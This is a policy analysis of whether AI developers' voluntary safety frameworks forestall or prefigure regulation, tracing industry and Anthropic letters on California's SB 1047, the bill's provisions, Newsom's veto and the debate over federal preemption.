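He added that a common practice can matter in court before any statute exists. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test for biological risks before releasing a model, one that skips the tests could find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care, even if it never promised to run them. This can put some legal pressure on such companies, though usually only after someone has been harmed.

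### What Anthropic said it wanted from the law

Anthropic described its own policy as a draft almost from the start. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told governments at Bletchley Park that responsible scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to enact Anthropic's policy word for word, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly had faults. He hoped they would turn the best parts of each company's framework into testing and auditing regimes.

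A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* was more specific. Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish a safety framework and the risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and to provide some way to verify what they said. It recognised that a company could satisfy such a law with a very weak framework, so it also wanted the law to reward good ones. A regulator might name the threats that every framework had to address, or set standards for the frameworks themselves. Anthropic had not settled on a method, but insisted that it be flexible. It also wanted the law to be simple and narrow, and warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the cause of preventing catastrophes.

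Anthropic had admitted that publication alone would not guarantee good policies, so it would be inconsistent for the company to later treat a law that required only publication as everything it had asked for.

Several of these witnesses had worked together. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content of its proposal and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing it. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their agreement therefore adds less support than it would if they had reached the idea separately, though none of this makes the argument wrong.

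### What the defenders concede

METR revised its proposal a month after publishing it, because readers worried that it seemed to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the revised text, METR describes the policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, and denies that it intended them as a substitute "now or in the future".

Christiano wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He had mostly seen people discuss them, and had recommended them himself, where the likely alternative seemed to be less action. His support therefore rests partly on a judgement that no stricter law was achievable. A reader who replied to him thought the policies would do harm even if they led to law. The reader argued that if companies persuaded governments to enforce frameworks the companies had written, the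 result would be a false sense of safety and a form of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves.

The frankest concession came in Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023). Karnofsky said that if the decision were his alone, the world would pause AI development immediately. He backed scaling policies as a compromise with people who disagreed, while accepting that governments might decline to regulate because of them, or might write them into law in place of something more ambitious. He had three answers:

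- Supporters of the policies should say openly that regulation is necessary, and that it should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.
- If there is strong political support for going further than the companies want, legislators will treat the companies' frameworks as a minimum. If there is not, it is still a major gain for industry standards to include conditional pauses.
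- It would be a mistake to fight a real improvement merely because people might think it was enough.

The first answer works only if company lobbyists are as candid as Karnofsky was, and a legislative committee is much more likely to hear from them than from him. The second assumes that the frameworks don't affect political support. The forestalling charge is that promises reduce that support, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. If a framework turns strong support for a law into weak support, Karnofsky would, by his reasoning, count the conditional pauses as a gain and overlook the law that the framework had prevented. His third answer is more persuasive as a reason to adopt a framework, but it doesn't justify stopping there.

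Wildeford conceded that companies often drop promises once public attention moves on. Google pledged in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, but removed the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He also worried that society might not be able to learn from AI disasters as it has from disasters in other industries. After Pennsylvania's Austin Dam collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe could be too large for anyone to correct the rules afterwards, so governments might have to intervene earlier than usual and risk some bad trade-offs. One reader thought he should have gone further and said that commitments could be counterproductive, by giving people a false sense of safety.

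In February 2026 Anthropic reviewed its own theory and claimed some success (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and governments in California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers to publish theirs. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this had mostly not happened. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, developers had released more powerful models. Federal action on safety had been slow, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

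This is a company's assessment of its own policy, but the failures it reported were unflattering. They support the draft-of-law argument in one respect, since a statute that relied on the quick tests of 2023 would soon have been out of date. They also show the argument's limits, because two years of trials had established that a large developer could write a framework, publish it and build many of the safeguards, but not that it could reliably tell when a model had crossed a threshold. A law that imposed safeguards at set thresholds would depend on developers being able to do this.

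### The case for leaving it to Congress

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter that asked for "federal policies – rather than state ones", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Anthropic also preferred federal law, but wanted state regulation as a backstop. The two companies reached different conclusions from a similar preference, so each premise behind it needs to be examined separately.

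The case for national rules begins with national security. A biological weapon made with a model's help in one state could kill people in all fifty, and foreign governments may try to steal the model's weights. Anthropic added that a federal law would strengthen the United States' position in negotiations with other countries. Keith reported that even Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad federal preemption, would have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

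But a danger to the whole country does not make one state's precautions harmful. If California made developers test for weapons risks, people in Ohio would benefit too, and federal officials could still do everything they could do before. Fiefia himself plans to reintroduce his safety bill, and says states have stepped in because Congress has not acted.

The next premise is that federal agencies have the necessary expertise. They know far more than a state legislature about bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and some of what they know is secret. The federal government also had an AI Safety Institute, which in November 2024 published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Alan Butler, the executive director of EPIC, has questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Federal expertise also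 doesn't require that only the federal government make laws, since a state can order a developer to meet a federal standard or submit to a federal test, if one exists.

Industry groups mainly emphasize the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules. Schruers, of the trade association CCIA, gave the example of states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also feared that states would define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses would withdraw some services from states where compliance became too difficult.

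Schruers's example is serious because a company cannot comply with two laws that contradict each other, but it comes from children's online safety. Laws on safety frameworks are less likely to conflict in this way, because a developer can usually satisfy several of them by meeting the strictest. Anthropic says it addresses the California, New York and European requirements through public documentation that includes one compliance framework. This is a large company's account of its own practice, and the burden of compliance could grow if states adopted different audits and reporting deadlines. That burden would hardly affect small businesses, however. SB 1047 applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model and used a very large amount of computing power, as Fortune (2024) reported that July.

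The final objection is that it is undemocratic for one state to set policy for the country. OpenAI had suggested that companies would leave California if SB 1047 passed. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called this a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any business serving Californians, wherever its headquarters were. This is a good answer to the threat of leaving, but it strengthens the democratic objection. A developer in Texas would have to follow California's rules or give up its Californian customers, and Texans would have had no vote on those rules. Eight members of Congress urged the governor to veto the bill, although their stated concern was the obligations it would place on companies that make and use AI.

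The reply is that Congress can override a state law at any time. Members of Congress who object to a state law's national effects would do better to seek a federal law overriding it than to write to a governor.

### If Congress does not act

All four premises concern which government would make the best rules, so they give little help if the choice is between a state law and no law. Congress's record suggests that this is often the choice. Altman asked Congress for AI regulation in May 2023. Fortune reported in July 2024 that Congress, after numerous hearings in 2023, had mostly given up on acting before the elections. In KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills*, Wiener said he would love "one unified, federal law" on AI safety, but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*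 quotes his similar reply to OpenAI, in which he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would.

Anthropic shared that doubt. In October 2024 it urged governments to act within eighteen months, and it wanted the states as a backstop because it worried that the federal process would be too slow. That period ended in spring 2026 without a comprehensive federal law. On the December 2026 panel that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within a year, and Butler did not expect a bill to become law in that time. Schruers, the industry's representative, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be.

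Someone who prefers a federal law therefore needs a further reason to defeat a state bill. One possible reason is that defeating it might make a federal law more likely. This is doubtful, because companies that face several different state laws have a strong reason to press Congress for a single one, and they lose much of that reason if the state bills fail. Another possible reason is that the state law might do harm before a federal law passes. A badly drafted law could waste safety staff's time or, as Anthropic feared, discredit all such regulation. But to show this, a company has to criticise what the bill contains, not just argue that states are the wrong level of government.

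A company that uses both defences also needs to explain why it praises experiments by companies but opposes experiments by states. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. METR and Karnofsky said much the same about companies. The company could say that its own policy binds only itself and is easy to revise, whereas California's law binds every developer with customers there. That is a reasonable distinction, but only a law can test how well a rule works when a regulator enforces it.

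### What each defence predicts

If frameworks are drafts of law, the companies that wrote them should support bills that copy them. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a developer that already follows its framework pays little extra when the framework becomes compulsory, while its competitors may pay a good deal. A company seeking regulatory capture would therefore support such a bill too. Accepting outside enforcement is stronger evidence, because the company gives up its freedom to reinterpret or drop the promise. Supporting a law stricter than the company's own policy would be stronger evidence still. METR expected outsiders to want such a law, and Karnofsky thought it necessary.

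Amodei met a weak version of the enforcement test in November 2024. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports that he said of AI companies, including his own, "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," and added that lawmakers would need to be careful about how they did it. He was answering a question at a government summit, not taking a position on a bill, so the statement committed him to little.

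These predictions are about the companies' motives. A legislator can use a company's framework as a draft whatever the company intended, even if it is lobbying against the bill. Wiener's office said that SB 53, his successor to SB 1047, "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning those of developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That press release, on the California Senate website, is good evidence that a lawmaker treated the commitments as a draft, but not that the companies meant them as one.

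If a developer objects only to state action, it should support a strict federal law when one is proposed, and work for it about as hard as it worked against the state bill. It should be reluctant to ask for federal preemption before Congress has put adequate federal rules in place, since that would leave the country with neither state nor federal rules. It should also be able to say which parts of the state bill it would accept in a federal one. A company that made this argument against a state bill and then opposed the same duties in Congress could no longer rely on it, unless it could point to a real fault in the federal drafting. Support for a strict federal bill is good evidence only if the bill has some chance of passing, because a company risks little by endorsing one that is bound to fail.

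In June 2026 Anthropic took a position that, on paper, fits both sets of predictions. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and called for independent evaluation, legal authority for the government to block dangerous releases, and fines that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The company opposed federal preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as this proposal, and even then wanted states to keep their powers over other subjects, such as child safety. But Anthropic drafted these terms itself, including the thresholds that decide which companies they cover, so the proposal is a weaker test than the company's response to a bill that someone else has written and that might pass.

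## What developers told California about SB 1047

SB 1047 came close to binding the frontier developers, so their letters about it show how they used their promises when a law was near. Senator Scott Wiener released an outline of the bill in September 2023, the same month that Anthropic published its first policy, and it already used the companies' vocabulary. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, AI labs "would be required to practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they would respond to any danger they found. Wiener introduced the full bill in February 2024.

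### What the bill required

Both houses passed the final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), in late August. It covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

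The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something criminal with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

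Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The bill listed nine things an SSP had to contain, including tests for critical harm, the conditions for a full shutdown, the procedure for changing the SSP, and requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. The state would have set these topics but left most of the content to the company. The developer would have published the SSP with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and shown the Attorney General the full version on request.

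The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Every year, a developer had to review its SSP, hire an outside auditor (from 2026) and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. It could not punish employees for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill also required firms that rented out large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

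Most of these duties had some counterpart in what the companies had already promised.

| Duty in the final bill | Nearest voluntary promise by August 2024 | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks; Meta had promised one by February 2025 | The Attorney General could read the full text and go to court over breaches |
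| Test for catastrophic abilities before release | White House signatories promised red-teaming by insiders and outsiders | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Anthropic would pause training or delay release; OpenAI would release only at medium risk or lower | A court could decide what was unreasonable |
| Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell short | Shutdown of models already in use |
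| Hire an outside auditor every year | White House signatories promised to let outsiders look for flaws in their models | A check on the company's compliance, with a published report |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | White House signatories promised to share information on dangerous capabilities with governments | A deadline and a named recipient |

### How the Attorney General's powers changed

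The August amendments mainly narrowed pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action against a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the earlier version required developers to test well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and let the state sue for large penalties over a substandard safety and security protocol even if nobody had been hurt. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen developers' risk assessments. An early draft of *SB 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) also widened the crime of perjury, so a developer who knowingly lied to the state could have been prosecuted.

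In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told two opponents of the bill, a start-up incubator and a venture capital firm, on 1 July that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic read the bill as giving the Attorney General broader powers. The August changes to the bill suggest that Anthropic was right, since Silicon Republic reported that they removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

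That summary slightly overstates what the Attorney General lost. Under the final text, the state could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was at most 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply with any part of the law, even if no harm had occurred. A developer that only failed to publish an SSP would therefore have faced a court order, but not the large penalty.

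The amended bill also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The original standard concerned the result, so a careful developer might still have fallen short of it. Under the new one, a court would have judged the developer's conduct by considering how good its SSP was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Voluntary practice would have helped to set the legal standard, because a company with a weaker SSP than its rivals would have been easier to sue.

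### Three uses of a promise

People arguing about a bill can use a voluntary commitment in at least three ways. They can present it as a reason no law is needed. They can list it among the things the federal government is already handling, which implies that a state should stay out. Or they can offer it as proof that a law is workable, since companies already do much of what the law would require.

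OpenAI, Anthropic and the main business groups did not claim outright in their letters that the voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary. The trade associations came closest in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a briefing timed for the vote, which a coalition of them sent to legislators on 23 August. The coalition called for a national approach that would avoid fragmented rules, and said this was "why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments.

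Taken literally, this means that companies made the commitments partly to get national rules instead of state ones, so their own lobbyists would be describing forestalling. But it is weak evidence, because a lobbyist wrote it thirteen months after the first companies signed, on behalf of far more businesses than had signed, and it may just be careless wording. The coalition also didn't mention that the White House had called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

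Two weeks later, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups, including CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade association, gave a different explanation in a letter asking the governor for a veto. They wrote that many of their members had supported the commitments because they wanted AI to be safe. They also argued that the federal government was already acting, and offered to support an executive order or a bill in California the following year. The groups were asking California to wait, with the voluntary commitments as a sign of good faith in the meantime. Offering to support some future bill is easy, and the coalition did not commit itself to any particular duty.

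The coalition also told the governor that SB 1047 required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability", but the amended bill required reasonable care. Its objection about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify, was stronger. The bill would have required a developer to consider what other people might do with modified copies, unless those people spent so much on fine-tuning that they became responsible themselves.

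### OpenAI's list of federal efforts

OpenAI (2024) used its commitments in the second way. Its 21 August letter to Wiener mentions the White House commitments twice, both times among things the federal government had done. The first mention follows several international agreements and comes just before President Biden's executive order on AI. The second is under a heading about existing federal efforts, where OpenAI writes that it "signed on to" the executive order, "that included a series of voluntary commitments". This is confused, because companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments came three months before this one, as OpenAI's earlier paragraph implies.

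The confusion matters a little because it makes the commitments look more official than they were. An executive order directs federal agencies and can lead to binding requirements, but the government could not enforce the commitments themselves. A legislator who read the letter quickly might have thought the commitments already gave Washington some authority over OpenAI's safety testing.

OpenAI never mentioned its Preparedness Framework, the closest thing it had to an SSP. Its reasons are unknown, but citing the framework would have been awkward, since a company that already tests its models and holds back dangerous ones has a harder time arguing that a law requiring this would slow innovation. A month earlier, Anthropic had cited OpenAI's framework to show that SSPs were not unusual.

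The rest of the letter was mostly about which level of government should act. OpenAI made the general case for national rules and argued that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand AI and weapons, leaving both with too little expertise. It was willing to leave subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states, and it invited them to help build data centres and power plants.

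OpenAI's letter shows that the company wanted federal involvement, but it gives little reason to think that the company wanted SB 1047's duties at the federal level, as it should have if it objected only to state action. OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported as examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models". It said that one would give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would give more people access to computing and data for AI research, and the third would pay for AI education. It described nothing in any of them that would make a developer test a model or withhold a dangerous one.

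The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent to the governor a day later, called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work, but did not mention the voluntary commitments. Evidently they were useful to the argument about federal work but not essential to it.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta at first let trade associations speak for them. Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter, that the companies began speaking for themselves in June, as the bill moved through the legislature with little resistance. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, wrote that the bill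 "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for events they were not equipped to prevent.

Neither letter, as the press reported it, relied on voluntary commitments, and Meta's main argument was hard to reconcile with them. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman as writing that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing in the bill, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. Five weeks earlier, in Seoul, Meta had promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop a model whose risks it could not mitigate. That promise was weaker than it appeared if nobody yet knew how to measure those risks.

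Meta could answer that a red team can look for dangerous behaviour without an agreed pass mark, but a court applying a legal standard has to decide whether the developer did enough. This was a fair worry in June, when the bill still required reasonable assurance. Democrats on the House Science Committee thought it remained a problem after the amendments. In a letter of 19 August, they called the standards and evaluations that the bill would depend on "significantly underdeveloped" and described AI safety as an unsolved technical challenge.

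Judges apply the reasonable care standard in fields where the technical rules are unsettled, and the bill required developers to consider industry practice and federal guidance as they emerged. But the less settled the field, the harder it is for a company to predict what a judge will find reasonable. Meta had particular reason to worry because it publishes its models' weights and cannot recall them. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside a developer's control, but Meta would still have had to judge, before releasing a model, what others might do with it.

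### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic cited its policy as evidence that the law could work. In a July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it said it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It also argued that promises were not enough, writing, "We do not believe that the private sector has adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks. The company still opposed the bill as it stood, but offered to support it if the legislature made a long list of changes.

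Anthropic drew another lesson from the same two launches. Its leaders had spent months writing the policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic reasoned that if the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen how they would work, a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things and lock the industry into them. It therefore wanted the law to require an SSP but said "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Anthropic was citing its voluntary practice to limit what the law contained, rather than to support or oppose having one.

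Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to publish or carry out an SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor SSP contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer is not to blame when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because a laptop cannot detect what its owner is doing, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse.

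The proposal would have let a company write a weak SSP and rewrite it later. But a company that ignored its current SSP could have been taken to court before anyone was hurt, which no voluntary commitment directly allowed.

The final text shows how much of the list the legislature accepted.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to a missing or neglected SSP, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly adopted: penalties only for harm or imminent threats, but court orders possible over any violation |
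| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Adopted |
| Drop the references to perjury | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected: 72 hours |
| Drop the identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Rejected |
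| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Rejected |
| Remove the catch-all clause on critical harm | Rejected |

Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would set a company's best people to writing a report when they were needed to deal with the incident itself. That is true of the first few days, but officials might be able to help with some incidents on the bill's list, such as stolen weights, if they heard quickly. A short first notice with a full report later would have met both concerns.

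State bodies would keep some regulatory power even without the Frontier Model Division. The state's Government Operations Agency would issue guidance on SSPs and set binding rules for the auditors, who would check compliance with the whole law, including the duty of reasonable care. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the size thresholds. Anthropic worried that state officials might use the audit rules to prescribe safety measures indirectly.

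In a letter to the governor on 21 August, signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It said it now believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain, and it did not ask the governor to sign. It particularly valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety and security protocols, because some companies had still not adopted such a policy, others had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

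Reporters had trouble classifying Anthropic's position. Silicon Republic counted the company among the bill's opponents on 22 August, while Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed it among the cautious supporters, with Elon Musk, the owner of xAI. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill.

### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

Nidumolu reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, that Wiener had revised the bill "to appease tech companies", partly on Anthropic's advice. The complaint behind such a description is that the amendments weakened enforcement. The July text would have let California penalise a developer for careless testing while there was still time to prevent a disaster, but under the amended bill the state would usually have had to wait for the disaster or an imminent threat.

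Anthropic thought that developers know their systems better than officials do, so a law that made them pay damages for catastrophes would push them to find whatever precautions worked. It wrote that even people who doubted the danger could accept such a law, because they could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

The argument is weak because most of the peril would fall on other people. Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows. A company worth $20 billion loses no more by causing $200 billion of damage than by causing $20 billion, because either would bankrupt it. SB 1047 was about this kind of harm. Insurance could help if the law required it and insurers insisted on good precautions. Anthropic mentioned insurance to the governor as one possible mechanism, but the bill did not include it.

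Anthropic's objection that the state lacked expertise was stronger. In 2024 hardly anyone could have written a good legal standard for testing whether a model would help to build a weapon, and a bad one might have kept safety staff busy with useless tests. Anthropic also presented the objection as temporary, telling the governor that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. In June 2026, just under two years later, it asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous releases.

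The legislature weakened the bill less than Anthropic had asked. It kept the court orders, the content requirements for SSPs and the broad whistleblower protections. The outside auditors would have let the state see a developer's precautions before anything went wrong. Wiener named Anthropic among those who had helped to "refine and improve" the bill.

The requests were partly self-interested, since a law with fewer duties costs less to comply with. But they do not look much like regulatory capture aimed at smaller rivals, because Anthropic asked for changes that would have made the law less likely to burden start-ups. It wanted the state to be able to raise the size threshold over time so that the law covered fewer models, and it wanted a higher bar before a company that fine-tuned someone else's model took on duties of its own.

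Anthropic was largely wrong in predicting that a narrower bill would win broader support. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the amended version, and the California coalition wrote that the amendments had touched only "the edges" of the bill. Korte and Gardiner's account from June suggests that the bill had not been in much trouble in the legislature before the concessions. The concessions may have made passage easier, but Wiener most needed to persuade the governor.

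### Promises as an argument for the bill

Wiener cited the companies' promises more than any of the companies did. He told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the large labs had already publicly committed to safety testing, and that he wanted to make those commitments law because voluntary ones "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures".

Senator Scott Wiener answered OpenAI in the same way on the day of its letter. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) quotes him as calling it a highly reasonable bill that asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test large models for catastrophic risk. He also said that OpenAI had not criticised any provision. This is nearly right. OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing SSPs that dealt with weapons, but not to what an SSP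 would contain. Wiener went too far in treating that silence as an admission that the duties were reasonable.

His main claim holds for testing, which the White House signatories had all promised in some form, but it is less accurate for the rest of the bill. None of the joint commitments exposed a company to damages, set a 72-hour deadline or gave the Attorney General access to its unredacted safety plan. Companies could have meant to keep their promises and still objected to these additions. But to make that case, they would have had to name the additions they could not accept. Anthropic did this, but OpenAI did not.

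The exchange also bears on the claim that voluntary commitments make legislators complacent. Wiener cited the commitments as a reason to legislate, and both houses passed the bill despite them. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported votes of 49–15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29–9 in the final Senate vote (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The commitments had not satisfied campaigners either. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political affiliate of the group whose newsletter had called voluntary commitments insufficient that spring. Some legislators might still have wanted an even stricter bill if the companies had promised nothing, but there is no sign of it in the letters.

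### What employees could report

Some of the companies' staff wanted more outside scrutiny than their employers did. In June 2024, workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter. Soon afterwards, an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which Wiener's bill then included. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) describes these events and links them to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had spoken out about the company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's policies protected employees' rights to raise concerns.

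An internal policy of this kind is itself a voluntary commitment. California law already protected employees who reported a breach of state law, but an employee who saw a company ignoring its own safety framework might have had no breach to report. SB 1047 would have closed much of this gap. Its final text would have let employees go to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill's other duties. The company would also have had to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and monthly updates on its response.

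Anthropic asked the legislature to limit the bill's whistleblower protection to reports of false statements about a developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) and failures to follow it. It feared that broader wording would encourage spurious reports that leaked trade secrets, and that including contractors would extend the protection even to food vendors. The final definition partly addresses the second concern, since it refers to contractors involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. The narrower protection would have suited a law that enforced only a company's own plan. It would not have helped an employee who thought the plan itself was inadequate, and under Anthropic's scheme no official would have checked the plan's adequacy in advance.

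### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how it selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could "give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

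In explaining his veto, Newsom did not mention the voluntary commitments or argue that companies could be trusted to look after safety themselves. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable.

He also rejected most of OpenAI's argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in addressing national security risks.

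Newsom's central objection was very similar to another industry argument. The trade associations had complained that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and so would miss dangerous models that were cheaper to build. The similarity does not prove that they persuaded him. He had warned in May against over-regulating AI and chasing "the shiny object", and the associations quoted those words when they asked him for a veto. A veto message is also a public justification, and it may leave out other things that influenced a governor, such as private meetings or the fear of losing companies to other states.

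Newsom's veto message comes closest to supporting the charge that voluntary measures forestall binding rules where he describes work already under way. He pointed to guidance on national security risks from the US AI Safety Institute, and to his own agencies' studies of AI threats to California's infrastructure. Anthropic had told him in August that the institute's guidance would probably be non-binding. So Newsom was arguing against a binding law partly by citing guidance that developers could probably ignore. But government experts were writing this guidance, and Newsom cited it as a source of evidence for future rules, not as a replacement for them.

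Newsom's objection to the size threshold was a weak reason for having no law. If a law that covers only the largest models gives false security, legislators can extend it to smaller ones, and the largest are covered in the meantime. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that the safeguards the governor described as an imposition mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That understates the duty of reasonable care and the attached liability, but it fairly describes what many of the bill's provisions required of a company that already had a framework.

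Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to amend it. He called the labs' commitments "admirable" but "not enforceable", and pointed out that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as narrower than SB 1047.

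## What developers asked for, and offered, on federal preemption

After Newsom's veto, it was still unsettled who would regulate frontier models. By early 2025 state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and the companies made their case to the new Trump administration, which had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy. Their replies from March 2025 are good evidence of what each developer wanted, because the companies wrote under their own names and could ask for anything.

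### The March 2025 submissions

OpenAI proposed that developers join a voluntary partnership with the federal government, sharing what they had learned and giving it access where appropriate, in return for relief from state AI bills. OpenAI counted 781 such bills so far that year. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes the company as wanting federal preemption with a "purely voluntary" national framework.

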